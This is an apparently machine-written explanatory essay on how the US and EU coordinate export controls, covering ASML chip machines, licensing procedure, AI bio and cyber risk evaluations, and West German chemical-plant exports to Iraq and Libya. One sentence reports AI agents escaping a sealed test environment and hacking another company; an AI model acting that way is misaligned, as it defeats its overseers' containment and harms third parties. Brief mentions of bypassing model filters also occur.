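# Catastrophic misuse, export controls and de-risking: how the United States and the European Union coordinate

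## How export controls work and why the two partners need each other

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item abroad, or to a foreign person, without a government licence. The United States and the European Union both use export controls to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from hostile states and armed groups. The two partners often disagree about which sales to stop, especially sales to China.

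One of these disagreements was over a machine made by ASML, a Dutch company whose equipment prints circuits on chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell its most advanced model to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. The machine cost $150 million and contained American parts. Washington could have required its own licence if those parts had made up more than 25% of the machine's value, but the US Commerce Department audited the machine and found the share too low, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. American officials lobbied the Dutch instead, and in July 2019 they gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. The Dutch licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the government did not renew it.

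In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules for civilian technology with military uses, issues licences and investigates breaches. Congress passes the statutes under which BIS works and can order it to tighten a control. The European Union splits this work between its institutions and its member states. The European Commission proposes export control law and updates the common list of controlled items. The Council, where ministers of the member states sit, adopts the law together with the European Parliament. National authorities in the 27 member states grant the licences, which is why the Dutch government, rather than the EU institutions, made the decision on ASML's machine.

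### Lists, licences, checks and catch-alls

ASML's machine needed a licence because it is a dual-use item. The Council of the EU's *European economic security* explains that dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as drones, toxins and advanced electronics. A buyer's good intentions do not change the classification, since a fermenter that grows cultures for a vaccine can also grow a pathogen.

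That description would fit a large part of modern industry, so governments narrow it with a control list, a published catalogue that defines each item by technical thresholds such as precision, purity or processing speed. The EU has one common list. The American equivalent, the Commerce Control List, gives each entry a code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the label EAR99 for items that fall under US export rules but are not on the list. Most EAR99 goods can go to most places without a licence. Thresholds give exporters certainty, but companies can also design products to stay within them. Nvidia, the American chip designer, built its H20 chip to fall within the US limits of the time, and in April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 as well.

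A licence is government permission to export a listed item. In the EU, it may cover an exporter's sale to one buyer (an individual licence) or its sales to several buyers or countries (a global licence). For low-risk trade, authorities publish general authorisations that any exporter may use on set conditions. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024, about 3% of the EU's goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Of 133,470 authorisations and notifications, 89,388 fell under EU-wide general authorisations and 18,549 were individual licences. Member states refused 487 transactions, worth €0.2 billion. In the United States, BIS denied 2% of 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, Marine Link reported. Licensing offices therefore mostly supervise trade that goes ahead, though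 the low refusal rates understate the effect of the controls, since a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

The office also has to judge the end use (what the buyer will do with the item) and the end user (who the buyer is). Dutch applicants must attach a statement, signed by the end user, that the goods will serve strictly civil purposes, and officials assess the risk of every application, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *What should I do if I have concerns about the end user*. Because a signature proves little, the United States also sends people to check. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the audit office of Congress, distinguishes pre-licence checks, which test whether a buyer is reliable, from post-shipment verifications, which test whether the goods arrived and serve the stated purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 such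 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and only 54 of them took place before shipment. For nearly all applications, officials therefore decide on the basis of documents and intelligence, and any visit comes after the item is already abroad.

A catch-all control covers items that no control list mentions. If officials suspect that an ordinary pump or valve will end up in a weapons programme, they can require a licence for that sale. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Do I need a licence to export dual use goods*, the foreign ministry contacts the company by telephone and registered letter. The control works only if somebody suspects the buyer before the goods leave. BIS maintains an Entity List of foreign companies and people whom it considers a security or foreign policy risk. Exporters need a licence to ship them many goods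 that would not otherwise require one. BIS added 142 names in 2025, and in February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, for supplying a company on the list.

### One application, from company to decision

ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) model in the 2018 case. ASML has needed a Dutch licence to ship some of them to China since 1 September 2023, and the Netherlands widened the rule a year later. ASML said that because of this change, it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export two models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, in a statement carried by Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*.

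ASML files the application and the end-user statement with the Central Import and Export Office, a customs office. That office would handle the case itself if the machine were going to a NATO country or Japan, but because it is going to China, the office forwards the file to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which can consult the intelligence services. The office and the ministry look for sufficient guarantees that the factory will use the machine for civil purposes. The office then approves or rejects the application on the ministry's behalf, normally within eight weeks. A rejected applicant receives a letter with the reasons and can lodge an objection, except where an arms embargo applies. The Government of the Netherlands describes these steps in *How can I obtain an export licence for strategic goods*.

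An American company that wants to export a chipmaking tool faces a longer process, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 750*, the licensing chapter of the US export regulations. BIS has nine days to approve the application, return it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or send it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State then have 30 days to recommend an answer, and BIS treats a failure to reply as consent. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides within 14 days. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a higher committee, which votes within 11 days. It can then appeal to a board under the Commerce Secretary, with the same time limits, and finally to the President. The stages add up to 90 days, the legal maximum.

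Time that BIS spends on a pre-licence check, on talks with a foreign government or on a delay the applicant has accepted does not count towards the 90 days. The average application took 38 days in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in calendar year 2025, although BIS handled fewer applications in the later period, about 30,500. GAO found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information. Officials in those departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

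### From CoCom to the four regimes

Both governments draw on international agreements when they write their control lists. The EU list follows decisions of four multilateral regimes, which are informal groups of states that agree on what to control and leave each member to enforce the controls under its own law. The model for this cooperation is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its western European allies founded in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had common lists, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to a target country needed the consent of all the others, so the United States could veto a Dutch or German sale.

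The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the bloc it was aimed at had disappeared. Its direct successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional arms and general dual-use technology, and its members include Russia, once CoCom's main target. Wassenaar took over much of the old list but dropped the veto over sales, so each state now makes its own licensing decisions.

The other three regimes began while CoCom still existed, each to address a narrower concern. India's 1974 nuclear test led supplier states to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Australia Group followed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and it now covers biological materials and equipment too. The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987.

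All four regimes decide by consensus, so one member can block a new listing. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP at Bocconi University, points out that EUV machines are on the Wassenaar list. The Dutch could therefore refuse the 2018 customer under an internationally agreed control, whereas the 2023 DUV rule is a national measure.

### Who holds what

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. American companies, the largest of which is Nvidia, dominate chip design. They also lead in design software, where Cadence is a major supplier, and in several kinds of factory equipment. Most of the factories that make the best chips are in Taiwan and South Korea, outside both partners' territory. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train most of the frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time.

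Europe's strength is in chipmaking machines. ASML is the only company in the world that makes EUV lithography systems. In 2025 it sold 48 of them and 279 DUV systems, and its total sales were €32.7 billion (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). ASML depends on German suppliers. Zeiss makes the optics and Trumpf the lasers, while the chemical company BASF supplies materials to the chip industry. ASML also depends on the United States, because the EUV light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. A leading Nvidia processor is an American design, printed in a Taiwanese factory using a Dutch machine with German mirrors.

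Besides chipmaking equipment, European companies export precision machine tools, laboratory and fermentation equipment and specialty chemicals, all of which are useful for building weapons. In the Commission's figures for 2024, nuclear materials and equipment made up 22% of the value of individual and general authorisations, information security products 21% and chipmaking equipment 9%. In AI itself, however, Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, judge that the EU lags in most parts of the technology, from computing power to models, so American export policy strongly affects European plans.

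### Why a control leaks when the other partner does not match it

If BIS forbids American companies to equip a Chinese chip factory but other governments allow the sale, the factory can buy from any Dutch or Japanese competitor that makes a comparable tool. The American company loses the order, and China still gets the chips. BIS told Congress that it is particularly concerned about gaps between its controls and those of allies on chipmaking equipment. The same problem arises with components. Calcara and Meyers describe US pressure on European governments to restrict exports of parts for lithography machines, out of fear that China would use them to build a rival to ASML. Such restrictions would hit Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

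The Dutch have the reverse problem. Their government says it controls DUV machines because they help to produce advanced chips, which can play a key role in military applications (*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). Withholding the machine achieves less if the buyer can import the finished chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip with about six times the processing performance of the H20, in return for a 25% fee. A European government that gives up machine sales to slow China's progress has no say in that decision.

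There are gaps inside the EU too. The Dutch rule covers exports from the Netherlands, and other member states need not have the same entry on their national lists. In April 2025, the Commission recommended closer coordination of these lists.

Even if every supplier follows a control, it can fail if its threshold is set in the wrong place. China has never received an EUV machine, yet in 2023 SMIC produced a seven-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone. Older DUV machines can make such chips by exposing the same layer several times. Some conclude that controls should cover more DUV machines. Calcara and Meyers cite the phone as evidence for a different worry, that the threat of being cut off drives China to develop its own technology faster. Matching controls would close the DUV gap but could also speed up that development.

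The costs of matching American controls also fall unevenly. China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), so roughly €10 billion a year is at stake for one Dutch company. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, after which the Commerce Department would apply them itself.

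### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- 2018: Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act; the Netherlands licenses an EUV machine for China.
- 30 June 2019: ASML's licence for the machine expires unused.
- 29 September 2021: The EU–US Trade and Technology Council meets for the first time.
- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 1 September 2023: The Dutch licence rule for DUV machines takes effect.
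- 7 September 2024: The Netherlands extends the rule to more machines.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces the withdrawal of its AI Diffusion Rule.
- April 2026: US senators introduce the MATCH Act.
- June 2026: A US export order cuts Europeans off from two American AI models.
- 4 December 2026: Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten announces a direct appeal to Congress, as reported in The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

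## What counts as catastrophic misuse, and the case for controlling exports to prevent it

The dispute over ASML's machines is about how good China's chips will become and what its armed forces could do with them. Governments also restrict exports because they fear catastrophic misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses a technology to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, for example through a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

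The word "deliberate" leaves out accidents. In 2026 autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked another company, according to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank. No attacker was using the agents, so the incident counts as a loss of control, not misuse. The harm must also be large. Using software to empty bank accounts is misuse, but only something far more damaging, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals or power supplies across a region, would be catastrophic. There is no agreed minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

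States can commit catastrophic misuse, but the idea matters most for small groups, which have rarely had the means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came close. Its members made the nerve agent sarin themselves in Japan, and in 1995 they released it in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

### Three other reasons for a control

A government may restrict the same item for reasons unrelated to such groups, such as denying a rival state a military advantage. That advantage can come from many small improvements in code-breaking, weapons design or logistics, and need not involve any single atrocity. The White House gives this kind of reason for its chip controls in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which describes denying adversaries computing power as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security".

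Economic rivalry is a separate reason for export controls, although governments seldom admit it. Calcara and Meyers find three competing aims in US export policy: withholding technology for security, preserving America's industrial lead, and using controls as leverage in trade deals. They cite the fees Washington has asked for on chip sales to China as a sign that security is no longer the only motive.

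The remaining reason to control exports is to prevent human-rights abuse. Governments can use spyware, software that secretly reads a person's phone, to hunt journalists and dissidents, even though it kills nobody directly and doesn't change the military balance. Since 2021, EU law has let national authorities require a licence to export unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression.

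The reason for a control determines whom it should cover.

| Reason | Whom the government fears | What the rule has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Anyone able and willing to cause mass harm, including its own citizens | The individual user and the use |
| A rival's military advantage | A state and the companies that supply its forces | The country of destination and the buyer's ownership |
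| Economic rivalry | Competing industries | The market, and the price of access to it |
| Human-rights abuse | Agencies that spy on or repress people | The agency's record and the law that binds it |

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders ten thousand AI chips. A terrorist group would have little use for a data centre of that size and could rent computing power almost anywhere, including in the United States. But the Chinese army might well become a customer of the cloud company. A rule that names China addresses that risk, and it needs to apply wherever the chips go, which is why the White House wants to explore location-verification features that would show which country a chip is in. The 25% fee on H200 sales does not address the risk, because paying the US Treasury a quarter of the price does not change whether the chips strengthen the Chinese army.

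Spyware sold to a police force raises the opposite problem. The police may belong to a friendly country, so a list of hostile states would miss the sale. Officials would also learn little by asking whether the product could cause mass casualties. They need to know whom the police intend to watch, whether a judge has to approve each case, and what happened to people the police have watched before.

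With a downloadable AI model, there may be no buyer to examine. The developer publishes the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can copy and run them. Requiring a licence for shipments to China would not stop a small group from using the model to make a weapon, since a group in Ohio or Bavaria can download the same file. A control can only be effective before publication, and it then restricts everybody, including citizens. Export rules are therefore a poor tool against misuse, although they are a reasonable one against military rivalry because they could still keep unpublished weights from a rival state.

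### Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence about beginners, from a study in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals, equipment and safety training, but no instructions.

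The trial mainly measured how many people completed three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for manual skills that people learn by watching.

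The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and with so few finishers the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for these models and users, but a moderate one is possible. Unlike a real attacker, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and users' skill with them keep improving.

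The models have since changed a great deal. Anthropic now offers its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to all customers and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser filters, for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The company measures both against two thresholds of its own, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 defines as follows:

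- **CB-1, for known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2, for new weapons:** the model can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one.

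Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, which it describes as a cautious assumption rather than a finding. It has not declared that any of them has reached CB-2, but in June 2026 it wrote that this was "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it again placed a new version, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

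The September system card gives the test results behind these verdicts. On virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. On two long exercises in planning how to acquire a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It did worse at designing DNA orders that would evade screening by DNA manufacturers, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Such scores are weak evidence about what a beginner could do in a lab, since the models in Hong and colleagues' trial had also done well on biology benchmarks.

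Anthropic also asked specialists to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate its contribution from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody rated it equal to a world-leading expert. The reviewers found that some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more and that some figures were guesses. Users who knew the field caught such errors, but others carried them forward.

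A more worrying result came from a defensive exercise in which five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to devise protection for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model.

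Together, the trial and the system cards tentatively suggest that AI adds more to the abilities of trained people than to those of beginners. The trial is out of date, though it is independent of the developers' own staff. The system cards are current, but they come from a company judging its own product against its own thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised the CB-2 threshold during 2026. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, lists the heavy dependence on human-run evaluations among its concerns about the CB-2 verdict. If the conclusion holds, it matters for export policy, because trained teams with money are more likely than lone beginners to belong to a state programme or to work under a state's protection.

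### Whether AI helps people attack computer systems

A high test score is better evidence of real ability in cyber attacks than in biology, because cyber attacks need no laboratory. A model that finds a flaw in a program can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, and test it immediately. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, one of its earlier models, on tasks such as developing exploits. In September, Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's cyber tests, and Anthropic called the new model's cyber capabilities the strongest of any model it had released.

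American officials accept this general view. In a one-page briefing, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) told members that frontier models can find previously unknown flaws, generate working exploits and carry out complex operations "with minimal human input". The US government is developing its own benchmark, but the National Security Agency, which will decide which models pass the threshold, is to keep it classified, so outsiders will be unable to check where the threshold lies.

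The same skill protects systems, because people must find a flaw before they can repair it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology companies and US agencies early access to Mythos so that they could fix their software first. In early June the EU negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The German Marshall Fund reports that the average time to repair a flaw fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread. Fable 5.1 lets any customer search source code for flaws, but its filters still block many of the steps that would lead to an attack.

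None of this shows that the models make a catastrophe likely. Disabling a power grid for weeks is much harder than breaking into a browser in a test, because it takes knowledge of the particular grid, persistence and luck. The evidence that AI adds to attackers' abilities is stronger for cyber attacks than for biological ones, but there is weaker evidence that cyber attacks would cause mass harm.

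### How Brussels and Washington write the danger into policy

The EU addresses these dangers through product regulation. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the EU market. To help companies meet those duties, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four risks that every company signing the code has to assess:

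- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

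Catastrophic misuse covers most of the code's weapons and cyber entries. It excludes loss of control and also most manipulation, which is deliberate but harms democracy and rights. For weapons and cyber attacks, companies must ask whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. The code also lists features that make a risk worse, including how a company releases its model, how easily users can remove the safeguards, and whether a small number of people could cause disproportionate damage.

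A company that signs the code must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the EU market. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess again. When the size of a risk is still scientifically uncertain, the code invokes the precautionary principle, so a result as uncertain as Hong and colleagues' would be a reason to keep testing. None of the four risks depends on a user's nationality, and the code contains no export rule.

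The American plan of July 2025 covers misuse and exports in separate chapters. The White House proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for weapons and cyber risks. For biology, it goes further and proposes a binding domestic rule that institutions receiving federal research money buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The export chapters, which focus on adversaries, call for tighter enforcement of controls on AI chips and new controls on components of chipmaking equipment. They also ask allies to adopt US controls and not to "backfill" by selling what American companies may not. Allies that backfill could face tariffs or US jurisdiction over their own products.

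The president followed with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It covers cyber risk but not biology. Developers may voluntarily ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model", and may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Prosecutors are to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licences for releasing them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats this point and contrasts it with the "top-down" approach of the Biden years. Later that month, the Commerce Department nevertheless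 used export law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

Both partners therefore worry about the same two kinds of attack, but neither has designed its AI export controls around them. European officials look at a model before it enters their market, wherever its developer is based. American officials rely on voluntary testing and criminal law to address misuse, and use export controls mainly against China.

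### The argument for export control

A supporter of export controls against catastrophic misuse has to defend four premises:

1. The technology adds materially to somebody's ability to do mass harm.
2. A government or a company can withhold it.
3. A rule based on borders or nationality withholds it from the dangerous users.
4. Allies have to match the rule, or those users will buy from them.

The first three make the case for a control, and the last makes the case for coordinating it.

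**Does the technology add enough?** Sceptics can point to the laboratory trial, in which beginners with AI did no better on the central tasks. They can also argue, with good reason, that restricting one model does little to prevent cyber attacks if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June after researchers got around its filters, but Anthropic then found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, according to the German Marshall Fund.

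Supporters answer that even a modest effect matters because the possible harm is so large. If a group has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a weapon, help that multiplies that chance by 1.4 still means the group will almost certainly fail. Whether the increase is worth preventing depends on how many groups try and how many people would die if one succeeded. This argument is sound but incomplete. It would also justify restricting textbooks and YouTube, so it needs a threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are attempts to set one. On current evidence, the premise is plausible for trained teams and unproven for beginners.

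Export controls assume that governments can withhold the controlled item. Customs officers can stop a fermenter, but software is easy to copy, and nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them. Foreign supply further weakens the assumption. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, which US export law cannot prevent.

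The premise still holds in a narrower form. Anthropic keeps the weights of Mythos on its own servers and can cut off a customer at any time, and according to the same commentary, Chinese developers are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. In cybersecurity, withholding such a model gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get a comparable tool. The benefit of a delay is less clear in biology, where vaccines, stockpiles and DNA screening take years to improve.

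The weakest of the four premises is that export controls stop the right people. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese group that attacked Japan, and the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory. A rule against foreigners would have stopped neither, but it would stop many harmless people. The June order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Europeans who used them to defend networks.

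The best reply is that export controls were meant to work alongside other measures. At home, a government has police, courts and safety rules, and can search a suspect's laboratory. It loses most of those powers once an item is abroad, so it has reason to check the buyer before the item leaves. This argument supports a licence system, in which officials look at each user, much better than a ban by nationality. Companies can make similar checks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations now apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These programmes can turn away an American with no legitimate purpose and, in principle, accept someone defending a French hospital's network.

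User checks have drawbacks too, because filters that block dangerous biology also block students and drug researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks in Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce such false alarms, while it continued to bar virology and toxicology work with possible weapons uses. A government that licensed every user would face the same trade-off with less information about what each user does.

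Allied cooperation might seem unnecessary for controlling frontier models, since most are American and Washington can act alone. Where China offers a substitute, European cooperation will not remove it. Small groups make the problem harder, because a group planning one attack may need only a single shipment from one careless country, whereas a rival army needs thousands of chips and a steady supply. Even if Washington and Brussels agreed completely, there would still be other sellers.

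For most other goods, though, the United States is not the only supplier. The German Marshall Fund argues that no control on frontier AI will be credible without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, because they hold essential parts of the supply chain. It also argues that the existing multilateral regimes update their lists too slowly for AI. The need for partners is clearer in biology, where European companies make much of the relevant equipment. A shared rule can help even if it leaves some routes open, because each seller it removes leaves an attacker with fewer, slower and more conspicuous options.

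It is also easier for the two sides to agree on misuse than on China. Both governments already name biological and cyber attacks as dangers, and a rule aimed at terrorists loses European exporters few customers. Disagreement starts when Washington asks allies to match its chip controls and justifies them, like the rules on misuse, as national security. A Dutch minister can accept that nobody should sell pathogen equipment to an unknown buyer and still deny that a ten-year-old lithography design in a Chinese factory threatens mass casualties. The United States has to persuade the Dutch that China's military progress is dangerous enough to justify the lost sales, and evidence about terrorists and viruses will not persuade them of that.

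## Industrial equipment and materials that can make weapons

A chemical weapons plant consists mostly of ordinary equipment, such as the corrosion-resistant reactors, pumps and valves that pesticide factories also use. West European companies sold such equipment around the world, so American officials who wanted to keep it from a particular buyer needed a European government to act. In the 1980s they pressed West Germany over companies that were supplying Iraq and Libya. West German officials did not dispute that poison gas was dangerous, but the country took most of the decade to close the gaps in its law.

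### The Kolb deliveries to Iraq

In 1984 UN experts reported the use of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun in Iraq's war with Iran. The West German Greens then asked their government about Karl Kolb, a laboratory supplier near Frankfurt that American officials had linked to the tabun. *Herstellung chemischer Waffen im Ausland mit chemischen Anlagen deutscher Firmen* (1984), a Bundestag paper on chemical weapons production abroad with German plants, contains the government's answer. Since 1975 Kolb and an associated company, Pilot Plant, had delivered seven pilot-scale glass laboratory plants, a size between the laboratory bench and the factory, and two plants for making pesticide ingredients. An Iraqi state body for pesticide production had ordered all nine for a complex near Samarra.

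The West German government said the sales were legal. It required a licence only for equipment "specially constructed" to make chemical warfare agents, and Kolb's plants came from a catalogue. Officials, with a government chemist, had audited both companies from late February 1984 and found no violations. The government maintained that the plants could not make nerve gas without elaborate additions. It also told the Greens that export checks could stop only goods on the control list.

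American pressure was uneven. In November 1983 the State Department sent Bonn a diplomatic note about German suppliers to Iraq, according to a US senator's later account in the Congressional Record, *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989). That same month the department concluded that Iraq had become able to use chemical weapons "with the essential assistance of foreign firms". Yet declassified records published by the National Security Archive show that the Reagan administration had decided to limit itself to "close monitoring" of the Iraqi programme. The administration cited its neutrality in the Iran-Iraq war, the need to protect its sources and the poor prospects of success.

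West Germany tightened its export rules in stages. From 15 May 1984 it required licences for five chemicals, and officials were to refuse a licence if they suspected a non-civilian use. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraqi chemical-arms trail may lead to West Germany* reported that Chancellor Helmut Kohl called for an investigation in July after an American tip. In August the government extended licensing to complete chemical plants and some equipment, particularly with Kolb's exports in mind. Kolb went to court over its blocked shipments and won, according to a White House report reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq Special Weapons* (1991). Prosecutors in Darmstadt did not bring charges over the Samarra complex until March 1991, when they indicted twelve people and one company.

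### Rabta and the change in German law

Libya's plant at Rabta was larger, and West German officials had known about it for longer. West Germany's foreign intelligence service reported in April 1980 that Libya was developing a factory for chemical warfare agents with help from East and West German experts. Companies from about a dozen countries eventually contributed, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*, and the West German company Imhausen-Chemie played the central role. Imhausen-Chemie secretly supplied a plant designed to make the nerve agents sarin and soman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*.

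Kohl and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, rejected the American accusations when they became public. Genscher said that Bonn would oppose attempts to hold his country responsible, according to JTA's *Germans to Investigate Firms' Connections to Libyan Plant*. The government soon conceded that there were "indications" Washington was right. In February 1989 German leaders admitted that they had known about the plant since 1980 and had known since 1986 that a German company was supervising its construction (Wisconsin Project's *Poison Gas Laws*), so a lack of intelligence cannot explain the delay.

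After the admission, the law changed faster than it had in the previous nine years. The cabinet introduced licences for plants that could produce biological agents and tightened the definition for chemical plants. In February 1990 Germany began to require a licence for exports to any country of the 50 chemical weapons ingredients on the Australia Group's list of precursors. That July it raised the maximum prison sentence for export offences from three years to ten. It also required German nationals to obtain a licence for activities connected with developing or producing weapons. A further law in October set a penalty of up to 15 years in prison for helping to produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, including for acts committed abroad.

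The United States kept pressing West Germany during these reforms. In June 1989 Secretary of State James Baker sent the West German government a formal letter urging it to prevent a private sale of chemicals to Iran, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Belgium, whose companies had also supplied Rabta, introduced its own new controls, according to *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (2018), the proceedings of a Brussels conference on the affair.

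In 1984 West German exporters needed a licence only for goods on the control list. By the end of 1990 they could also need one for unlisted goods because of their part in a weapons project. The EU's first common dual-use regulation, adopted in 1994, included a similar catch-all control on unlisted goods for weapons of mass destruction. Flanders and Wallonia now go further and require a licence for an unlisted item as soon as the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

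### How the Australia Group's lists work

The Australia Group has 42 member countries plus the EU, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS updates export controls for changes agreed by Australia Group* (2024). Its lists cover chemical precursors, pathogens and toxins, and the equipment for producing them. Precursors and viruses are fairly easy to list because they have names and laboratories can identify them, but the lists have to describe equipment by what it is made of and what it can do.

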